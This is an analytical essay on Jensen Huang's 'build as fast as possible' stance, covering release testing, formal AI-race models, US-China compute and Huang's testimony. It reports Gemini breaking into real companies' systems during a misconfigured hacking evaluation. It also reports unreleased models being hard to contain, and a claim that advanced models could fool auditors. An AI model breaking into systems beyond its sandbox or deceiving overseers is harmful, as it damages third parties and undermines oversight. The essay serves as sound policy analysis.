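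The rule has practical advantages over pacing. Nobody has to measure America's lead over China, and rival labs don't need to agree on anything. A finished product is also easier to test than a rate of progress.

Huang's rule resembles the way companies develop drugs and aircraft. No agency tells a drug company how quickly to look for new molecules, or an aircraft maker how quickly to design a wing, but neither may sell the result until regulators approve it. But his rule differs from American practice at the later stages.

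| Stage | New drug | New aircraft | AI model under Huang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early design | The company sets the pace | The company sets the pace | The lab sets the pace |
| First tests that could hurt people | The company must file its plan with the Food and Drug Administration, which can block the trial | The prototype needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration | The lab must contain the test |
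| Sale | The agency decides | The agency decides | The lab decides, perhaps with advice from auditors |

The drug comparison supports Huang on early design, where speed does little harm because people can't get hurt. It supports him less on who decides when a product can be released, because a drug company that believes its product is safe still has to convince the government.

The comparison with drugs and aircraft weakens his case at the testing stage, between building and release. Regulators review a drug before the first volunteer takes it, and test pilots generally have to keep a new aircraft away from crowded areas. If AI labs followed the same practice, someone outside the company would approve any potentially damaging test before it began.

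AI labs use unreleased models internally for research on their successors. Neither industry has a real counterpart to this. A drug company, for example, doesn't give its scientists an unapproved drug to make them better at inventing the next one.

### Gemini's break-ins during a test

A model can therefore do harm before the release test applies. It may learn by acting in simulated environments during training, have hacking tools during testing, and have access to the company's own systems during internal use. The harm it could do depends largely on what it can reach.

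Google had confirmed a case of this kind on 18 September, the day CBS released its excerpt. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies in May, during a test run by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a piece of information. The target was supposed to be a fictional company inside a closed environment.

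Two mistakes turned the exercise into a real attack. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it found login details in a public repository and used them to enter protected systems.

Google said Gemini stopped each time it detected its mistake, did no damage and was not misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that the model reportedly took no information, and attributes the episode to human error.

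Google's account is plausible. Gemini was pursuing the aim its testers had given it and was wrong about where it was. It also stopped, as a developer would want, whereas the OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. The break-ins would still count as misalignment under a broad definition, but the classification matters little for Huang's rule. Gemini stopped only after it was inside, so even a model with the right aims can break into a stranger's computer if its testers make a mistake.

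The case partly supports Huang, who had told Klein that containment was an engineering problem. An overlapping name and an open connection are ordinary engineering problems, and Irregular says it has fixed them.

The break-ins are also awkward for Huang because they happened during the kind of evaluation that is supposed to show whether a model is ready, and a release test requires labs to do more of it. If evaluation grows tenfold, as he expects, there will be more chances for such mistakes unless containment improves at least as fast.

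Irregular told Axios that the same problems had led to similar incidents with models from labs other than Google, and Sabin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had comparable breaches. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

Irregular says it told the labs about the break-ins in late July, roughly two months after they happened. Google informed the three companies but felt that the matter did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Huang wanted the government to apply the laws it already has, which is difficult if the authorities don't hear about such incidents.

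### Models the labs have not released

On 24 November, two months after the interview, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on internal debates at both companies, using more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

According to the sources, those models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some people inside the companies thought researchers could fix this, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Mills also writes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack.

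Two dozen anonymous sources can reliably describe a debate, but they can't show how many of their colleagues agree with them, and worried people have more reason to call a journalist. The gap between internal and public models is easier to confirm. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

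The staff were also discussing whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the company. Under Huang's rule this would be acceptable, even responsible, because the lab wouldn't be releasing a model it can't control. The lab could then use that model to build a stronger one, keep that one inside as well, and continue without ever having to show that a model is under control. Outsiders would probably also know less about each new model, because they would have no product to examine.

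OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases, which is more or less what Huang asked for. Anthropic's spokesperson went further, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. It said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

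If the sources were right that containment may be impossible, the labs were close to the point at which Huang said they would have to shut down. Neither company said it had reached that point. Huang left the decision largely to the labs' executives. Mills also reports that some employees feared these executives would put profit before safety and thought them out of touch with how serious the risks were.

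### Extending the controls inside the lab

Huang's best reply is that no part of his approach has to wait until release. When Klein asked about Hugging Face, Huang named containment before alignment, and containment is a control on testing. A lab could apply the same engineering whenever a model gains access to something new. Before a model enters a hacking exercise, or staff start using it for research, the lab would check that the environment is closed and that the model has only the access it needs.

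Auditors could check much of this, including whether a test environment has an internet connection and whether a fictional company shares its name with a real one. They could also insist that a lab and its contractor write down who is responsible for each safeguard, which might have prevented the confusion between Irregular and its clients. Huang backed outside auditors in the interview, and six companies, including Nvidia, agreed in December to hire them.

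This is a good reply to the Gemini case, but it is less certain to work for the models that worried Mills' sources. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and they could fool an auditor too. Shutting off a network connection still helps against a very capable model, but a lab that wants its models to do useful research has to give them some access.

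The reply also changes the rule of building as fast as possible. Each check takes time, and a check is of little use if a lab can't fail it, so some models would have to wait. A lab could then develop models only as fast as it could contain and verify them. Amodei proposes much the same pacing, but with government help. Huang would leave the work to each company under existing law, which doesn't settle who would stop a lab that failed an audit and carried on.

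## The case against racing, and what can be said for Huang

Huang's advice to go as fast as possible, whatever anybody else does, is a claim about strategy. Economists and philosophers had been debating such claims about AI for more than a decade before the CBS interview, and hardly any of them were responding to Huang. Few people seem to have replied directly to his call for speed, and the best-known person who answered him by name that autumn was mostly defending a probability estimate.

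### Replies to Huang by name

Geoffrey Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October, three weeks after Huang told Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. According to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026), Hinton said his 10% to 20% figure for extinction was meant to point to a serious risk, not to predict anything specific. He said people who hear that a bus has a 10% chance of crashing don't get on it. He added that the idea of rogue agents communicating with each other had sounded like science fiction a few years earlier and had since come true. This partly answers Huang's complaint about Hinton's record, though being right about agents doesn't make 10% the right number for extinction.

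Huang had also called it irresponsible to state such numbers. Hinton replied, in 快科技's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026), that the irresponsible ones are researchers who keep quiet despite believing AI may threaten human survival. Who is right depends on how large the risk is, which the exchange does not settle.

Neither reply concerns speed. Mowshowitz came closer in November, when he argued that Huang's efforts to sell chips to China had made American labs hurry. In October, Search Engine's podcast *One man could slow down AI. He won’t. Why?* (2026) described Huang as arguably the one person who could slow the AI race. That probably overstates his power, since several of Nvidia's biggest customers are building their own chips and Nvidia's board could replace him if he turned away orders. But Huang supplied most of the competitors, which gave him more influence over the race than any commentator had.

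At least one writer also supported Huang by name. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), written two days after Amodei's essay, Parekh agrees with the dissent Huang had voiced before the essay came out.

Most critics of AI races were writing about governments or the whole industry. Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argues in *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026) that governments can correct rules that turn out too strict, but may not be able to undo the consequences of rushing. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. Huang's "anybody else" could refer to the rivals in either race.

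Unlike a passenger who stays off Hinton's bus, a lab that stays out of an AI race can still suffer from a disaster that somebody else causes. Staying out therefore protects the lab only if its absence makes the race less dangerous, and most formal models of AI races are attempts to work out when it does.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Models of AI races descend from economists' work on patent races around 1980, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts. The best-known early model appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

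In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

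Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. Against that, its AI is now riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those make up 1/*n* of the total, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

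*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A higher *µ* means more safety, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

That formula applies when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

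| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a team that can see a rival close behind. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team, so a leader far enough ahead takes no risks.

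Adding teams usually increases the danger, but a larger field can be safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the winner is unlikely to be a team so weak that it took risks to win.

The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the model assumes that teams choose once, can't react to one another or make agreements, and do no harm before one of them wins. The Hugging Face incident already contradicts the last assumption. The direction of the effects is more robust than the percentages. Competitors take more risk when they are close together and when each dreads the other's success, and both conditions fit the way many Americans talk about China.

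### Why labs race when they expect to lose by it

A more recent model divides each firm's money and compute between speed and safety. It comes from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. This is almost certainly the University of Chicago working paper cited by Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, a Newsweek article that argues for speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or beat people at a wide range of mental work.)

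As more firms enter, each one moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, executives who warn about AI while building it need not be hypocrites or, as Huang had wondered, looking for attention.

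The model offers some support for a chipmaker like Huang. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they don't always make it more dangerous. When there are few firms, each may spend part of any additional compute on safety, and the risk can fall. But the finding about commitment counts against him. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will move more carefully, they should slow down. In that case a firm's pace affects everyone else's, and ignoring its rivals is a mistake.

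It is unclear how much the number of firms matters. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two players, and that adding more reduces recklessness. He also found that the most reckless player alone determines how much activity the competitors can settle on. Because Polborn reached opposite results about the number of firms from different assumptions, the models are weak support for merging labs. Their results are more consistent about what happens when each competitor ignores the risk it imposes on the others.

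### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers helps show when Huang's advice is right. Two sides, say the United States and China, each choose to race or to pace themselves. If both pace themselves, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3 rather than 2, because faster AI brings benefits to both sooner. The starting payoffs therefore reflect Huang's point about prosperity.

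We can then add a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 100, whoever caused it. It happens with probability *p*₁ if one side races and *p*₂ if both do. Subtracting 100 times the probability from each payoff gives these results.

| Risk if one races, if both race | Both pace | One races (racer, pacer) | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 2 each | 4, 0 | 3 each | Race, whatever the other does |
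| 1%, 2% | 2 each | 3, −1 | 1 each | Race, whatever the other does |
| 3%, 5% | 2 each | 1, −3 | −2 each | Do what the other does |
| 3%, 7% | 2 each | 1, −3 | −4 each | Pace, whatever the other does |

With no risk, Huang is right, because racing is a dominant strategy and leaves both sides better off than pacing. At a risk of 1% or 2%, racing is still dominant, because a side gets 3 rather than 2 if the other paces, and 1 rather than −1 if the other races. But this is now a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides race and get 1 each when they could have paced and got 2 each.

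At 3% and 5%, a side should pace if it expects the other to pace, because 2 is better than 1, and race if it expects the other to race, because −2 is better than −3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each on their own. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race, with fewer dangerous mistakes as part of the reward for cooperating. Their article was about the two governments and appeared eight months before Huang spoke to CBS.

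At 3% and 7%, each side should slow down even if the other races, so the right policy would be to slow down "irrespective of anybody else," in Huang's phrase.

These results all follow from three conditions. If the other side paces, racing is better when *p*₁ is below 2%. If the other side races, racing is better when *p*₂ exceeds *p*₁ by less than 3 percentage points. Both sides do better by racing than by pacing together only when *p*₂ is below 1%. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, each of these limits falls to a tenth of its value. So even a small risk can make Huang's advice bad for everyone. If the risk is more than 10% within a decade, as Hubinger estimates, "irrespective" is hard to defend for either size of loss unless slowing down would barely reduce the risk.

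The table also supports Huang in one respect. If Americans were certain that China would race, racing would be the better response in every row except the last. An American slowdown that didn't affect China is hard to justify unless the second racer adds a lot of danger.

The two sides may also disagree about the risk. Suppose American leaders accept Huang's estimate of zero and Chinese leaders believe the estimates of 3% and 5%. The Americans race, and the Chinese race because the Americans do, although they would have preferred to pace together. The side with the lower estimate determines how fast both go, much as Polborn's most reckless player does. The roles could just as easily be reversed.

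According to the summary in 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋接受纽约时报专访* (2026), Huang told Klein that the United States and China need to cooperate on AI safety because unsafe AI on either side harms everyone. Anyone who believes that has a reason to care how fast the other side builds AI, unless they think there is no risk.

### Can pacing be in a country's own interest?

Theorists disagree about how often the bottom two rows apply. *Racing to the Precipice* lets teams choose any level of safety, but assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is bad enough compared with the prize, pausing is in each state's own interest.

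They find four possible "worlds", three of which resemble rows of the table. In Preemption both sides race, in Trust each wants to pause if the other will, and in Safe Harmony both pause. The fourth, Subversion, can occur only when one side is ahead. The leader is likely to win anyway and pauses for fear of a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Preemption is most likely when the two sides are about even.

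The 15% is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers, and nobody has measured it. Two of the seven also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, they think the room for a moratorium looks limited for now, and that it grows as governments come to fear losing control.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that players race however large the catastrophe is. The catastrophe would hurt both players, so it cancels out when each compares its options. Something similar happens in the worked example if the risk is the same whether one side races or both do. A second racer then adds no danger, and pacing against a racer only gives up the prize. So the size of a possible disaster is not enough to justify restraint, and a country also has to believe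 that its own restraint would make the disaster less likely.

The most detailed treatment of racing between labs is Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (24 September 2026), which begins with Amodei's essay. In its model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow as the gap widens. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. When it is high, the firms pace themselves, and in between, either can happen.

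The trade-off is fairly simple when the risk is constant. A firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*, so when both race, both profits grow at *α* − *β*. Pacing in step with safety research gives up a share 1 − *g* of that growth. If *λ* is the yearly risk from racing, the firms do at least as well by pacing together when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

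If racing would make profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the risk has to reach about 5% a year before the firms choose to slow down. Most people outside the firms would want them to slow down long before that. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if they also care about harm to society. Still, the result is awkward for Huang's view that labs are "companies with agency" who can decide for themselves when to hold back, because a lab could weigh its interests rationally and keep going at a risk that nobody else had agreed to.

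### The American lead and Huawei's advice

The two sides in the worked example are equals, but the United States has far more AI compute than China. Croucher reports estimates by Epoch AI, a research non-profit, that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and roughly 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which is a ratio of about seven to one.

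Epoch also estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent in computing power to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI compute. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. Public allegations alone, most of them unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000. Epoch's compute shares are based on customs data, which may well miss smuggled chips. If the data miss all of these chips, China's share would be closer to 15%, and the American advantage about five to one.

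These figures weaken two of Huang's claims. Buyers don't usually pay smugglers for something they have plenty of, so it is hard to believe that China had all the chips it needed. And the controls have clearly limited China's supply, even with so many leaks. But Huang can point out that an advantage of at least five to one in compute has not given the United States a lead of many years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models were behind their American rivals by "several months or more", in Croucher's paraphrase, and Huang himself had put the gap at six months. Talented researchers, more efficient methods and copying evidently make up for a good deal of China's shortfall in compute.

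Six months is still a lead, and it may represent more progress than it used to. In November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, as measured by the company's internal index. If Chinese labs are still six months behind, the gap now contains as much progress as about eleven months did at the old rate. METR thought most of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Chinese labs could get the same benefit when their models are good enough, but automated research needs chips, and they have fewer.

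In September Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, seemed to say clearly that China would not slow down if America did. At a press conference in Shanghai, reported in *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), he said that American labs, with their massive computing power, might perceive a type of risk that Chinese labs could not. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel it too. He then said that the industry had to balance driving AI forward with managing its risks.

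Huawei sells AI chips, so Xu had much the same commercial interest in speed as Huang. But Huang wanted speed because he thought the danger was imaginary, while Xu took the Americans' reports seriously and thought his own side was too far behind to check them. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, agreed with the premise that people at American labs may see more dangerous things than people at Chinese ones. Amodei had made a similar argument about the models of 2023.

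Xu's remark is weaker evidence against pacing than it seems. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm that is behind always races until it catches up. Only the leader stops, and it waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. One would therefore expect Chinese labs to sprint now whether or not they would pace later. Their sprint does rule out an early deal in which both sides slow down equally from where they are. Xu's remark also suggests that American labs could, without giving up much, show Chinese researchers what went wrong in the American tests. Armstrong and colleagues warn against sharing information about capabilities, but a frank account of an accident mainly changes how large the other side thinks the risk is.

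### Did chip sales push American labs to go faster?

On 17 November, five days after Huang resigned, Mowshowitz published the most direct attack on Huang's part in the race. In *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Nvidia's campaign to get chips to China badly hurt America's position. He writes that this "has forced our AI companies to push forward faster and harder" and made sensible AI policy much more difficult. He blames Nvidia for smuggled chips and remote access to chips abroad as well as for legal sales. Investigations into the smuggling were still under way.

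His argument has theory behind it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity towards its rivals. Halving the lead therefore halves the leader's safety, unless it was so far ahead that it had some lead to spare. Amodei's plan is similar in that he would let the democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Each month that Nvidia's chips took off the American lead therefore left one month less for the kind of pacing he proposed.

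But Mowshowitz offers little evidence that a shorter lead pushed labs to speed up, rather than just leaving them less room to slow down. American labs had strong reasons to hurry even without China. More than 1,300 of their employees had complained of competitive pressure between companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are far closer to one another than a Chinese lab is to any of them. Fear of China probably mattered more in Washington, where it gave politicians a reason to reject limits. "Forced" is too strong, though China probably had some effect on the labs' pace.

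Mowshowitz's charge depends on American labs responding to their rivals, which they do. If they had followed Huang's advice and gone at full speed irrespective of anybody else, progress in China could not have made them go any faster, and the charge would fail.

The usual defence of chip sales, which Huang made for years, is that a ban drives China to build a rival industry. Some analysts who don't profit from the sales agree. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that depriving China of American chips would push it to develop its own more effectively and eventually weaken American leadership. This can be true even though chip sales also help Chinese labs. The sales help immediately, while a rival industry takes years to build, so people who expect the dangerous period to come soon will care more about the help to the labs.

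### The trouble with checking

The most practical objection to pacing is that a country or company can't easily tell whether its rival is doing it. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a training run looks much like any other use of a data centre, and a better training method may leave no visible sign.

Fudenberg and Koh treat this as a delay. In one version of their model, each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which makes cheating more tempting. This fits late 2026 uncomfortably well, because the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI are unreleased.

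The newer result also seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose once, so they can use what they learn only to decide how big a gamble to take. In the newer one, firms keep adjusting their speed, so they can respond if a rival cheats, and the prospect of that response helps keep both honest. Real labs adjust constantly, so the newer result is probably the better guide. It supports the case for Amodei's outside evaluators, who would shorten the delay between American labs, though nobody had an equivalent for Chinese labs.

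The size of the lead makes this urgent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models verified restraint between countries, assumes that the follower is six months behind and considers a pause of 36 months. A leader that wants to stay in front can't pause alone for six times the length of its lead. Both countries would have to keep to the pause for years and pay for the monitoring. Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement when he wrote in June. The two governments began to talk about AI that autumn, but inspecting each other's data centres would require much more than talks.

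This part of the case for Huang is strong, but it doesn't justify building AI "irrespective of anybody else". If it is hard to check what others are doing, a government has a reason to invest in better ways of checking. Those would be useful only if the government might change its own speed based on what it found.

### What a delay would cost

Huang's prosperity argument is the other serious reason to keep going. If better AI will save lives, people die while they wait for it. Roussel and colleagues also quote a competitive argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warns that a one-sided moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

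The argument about lives can be tested with a rough calculation. About 60 million people die each year. If pacing delays AI by a year, and that AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, the delay leads to 600,000 more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.0075 percentage points. For someone who expects AI to prevent half of all deaths, the threshold is fifty times higher, at 0.375 points.

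Both figures are well below the risks that people like Hubinger and Hinton talk about, but the second is not negligible. Someone who thinks that AI will soon cure most diseases, and that a year's safety work would remove little of the danger, can reasonably oppose the delay. Huang's case would be stronger in that form than if it assumed no risk. He would have to estimate how much good a year of faster progress would do, and his critics how much a year's delay would reduce the danger.

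The calculation covers only deaths. Among other things, it leaves out the wealth that faster AI would create, which would strengthen the case for speed, and the people who would never be born after an extinction, which would strengthen the case for caution.

### Sprinting to buy time

Croucher makes an argument that Huang could have used, and it takes the danger seriously. He reasons that if AI is starting to help build its successors, a lead in compute can compound. He concludes that the United States should build faster at home, guard its chips much more closely, and then use its wider lead to be more careful about safety.

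The order of events matters, as another invented example shows. Positions are measured in months of progress at China's current speed. The United States starts six months ahead of China, and safety research is level with American AI. China and safety research each make one month of progress per calendar month. In the first plan, American AI advances at one and a half times that speed for a year and then stops for six months. In the second, it keeps pace with safety research.

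| | China | Safety research | American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| After a 12-month sprint | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| After a further 6-month stop | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| After 18 months at a steady pace | 18 | 24 | 24 |

The sprint doubles the lead to twelve months, as Croucher would want. But it also puts American AI six months ahead of safety research, and waiting for that research to catch up uses half of the new lead. By the eighteenth month everyone is where a steady pace would have taken them, except that the world has spent a year and a half with AI that was ahead of the research on controlling it.

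That result depends on safety research moving at a fixed speed, and Croucher's best answer is that it wouldn't. Stronger models may be better subjects for safety research, as Amodei argued, and they may do some of the research themselves. If the sprint speeds up safety work enough, the sprinter comes out ahead. Nobody knows whether it would, and Amodei and Pachocki had both reported that safety was falling behind while their labs were moving fast. The plan also needs someone to stop the sprint at the right moment, when the lead is most valuable and a competitor in San Francisco is still racing.

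Guarding chips has no such drawback, because it can lengthen the lead by slowing China without making American AI less safe. But Huang opposed that part of the plan. Croucher concludes that the more research AI does, the more each diverted processor is worth, and that selling even H200s to China case by case becomes harder to justify. Croucher's case for an American sprint depends on how far behind China is and on keeping it there, so it supports building fast, as Huang wants, but not selling chips to China or building "irrespective of anybody else".

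## Safety commitments, Huang's resignation and his testimony, September to December 2026

The largest American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They made voluntary safety commitments, and the White House didn't ask any of them to slow down. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the premise of Amodei's plan a "sick conspiracy". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord isn't limited to systems smarter than people.

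The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to check against.

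These terms don't limit how fast a lab may develop AI, though an audit could slow a lab down if the auditor found a fault and the lab chose to fix it before continuing. Amodei had wanted evaluators to have an employee's access and legal backing, and a hired auditor may have neither. The accord suited Huang fairly well, since he had already backed outside auditors and opposed new laws on AI. It had little to do with Nvidia's main problem that autumn, because a team that tests models wouldn't ordinarily check where the company's chips end up.

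After a September summit, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that neither side had put this in writing. The talks suggest that the rivals may be able to agree on dangerous uses of AI, which is roughly what Huang had proposed to Patel in April, but they are not evidence that either government would coordinate on how fast to develop it.

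### The resignation and the return

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member on 12 November, effective immediately. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement and appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) attributes the resignation to mounting pressure over extramarital affairs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, reports that US officials suspect one of the women, a former executive at Nvidia customer Megaspeed, of spying for China. Huang says that he did not believe she was a spy and that he gave her no confidential information. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

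Huang was away for 11 days. On Wednesday 18 November the new chair of the board, Harvey Jones, ruled out his return (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*). The following Monday the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candour and were confident, based on what senior government officials had told them, that his return posed no national security risk.

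That assurance would be more credible coming from somebody without a stake in the outcome. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang disclosed that Trump phoned him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to put officials in touch with the board. The officials may have had good grounds for what they told the directors, but they worked for a president who wanted Huang back.

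Several investigations were still open in early December. A committee of Nvidia's independent directors was looking into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. Two House committees and the Senate Banking Committee were examining Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. On 4 December Nvidia also delayed its quarterly report to the securities regulator, citing a "material weakness" in its controls, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Congress Roasts Jensen Huang*. (The term means a flaw in a company's internal checks that could let a significant error into its accounts.)

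The scandal affects how much people should trust claims that rest on Huang's word, such as his assurances about where Nvidia's chips go. It probably also reduced his influence in Congress, though clearly not with the president. It doesn't affect whether building AI as fast as possible is good advice, because that depends on the chance of a catastrophe and the benefits of faster progress.

### Smuggling and what Nvidia knew

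Members of the two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on Tuesday 1 December. On Thursday, the Senate Banking Committee questioned him for about three hours at a public hearing on export controls. In June he had declined to appear before the same senators at a hearing on AI, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

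The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, began by asking whether anybody was smuggling chips. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang answered. In 2025, he had claimed there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Huang then explained how Nvidia's chips could reach China even if the company obeyed every export rule. In the exchange reproduced in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), he says that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud providers. A machine can be diverted at any of those steps, so he wanted the government to help monitor the whole chain.

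This is plausible for a server that changes hands several times, but it explains less about Megaspeed, which was Nvidia's customer. House Republicans say Huang couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why the sales had stopped. In late November Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company may buy, turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to the former Megaspeed executive.

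His wording on Megaspeed changed between the two hearings. On Tuesday he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips to China. On Thursday he wrote that he "did not believe" it was doing so and wanted to find out the truth about the reports. Scott asked about the past tense.

Huang also told the senators he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them. A company that asked its customers few questions could truthfully say the same. US export rules set a stricter test. A seller can count as knowing about diversion if it was aware that diversion was highly probable and deliberately ignored the evidence. It is up to the investigators to determine whether Nvidia did that.

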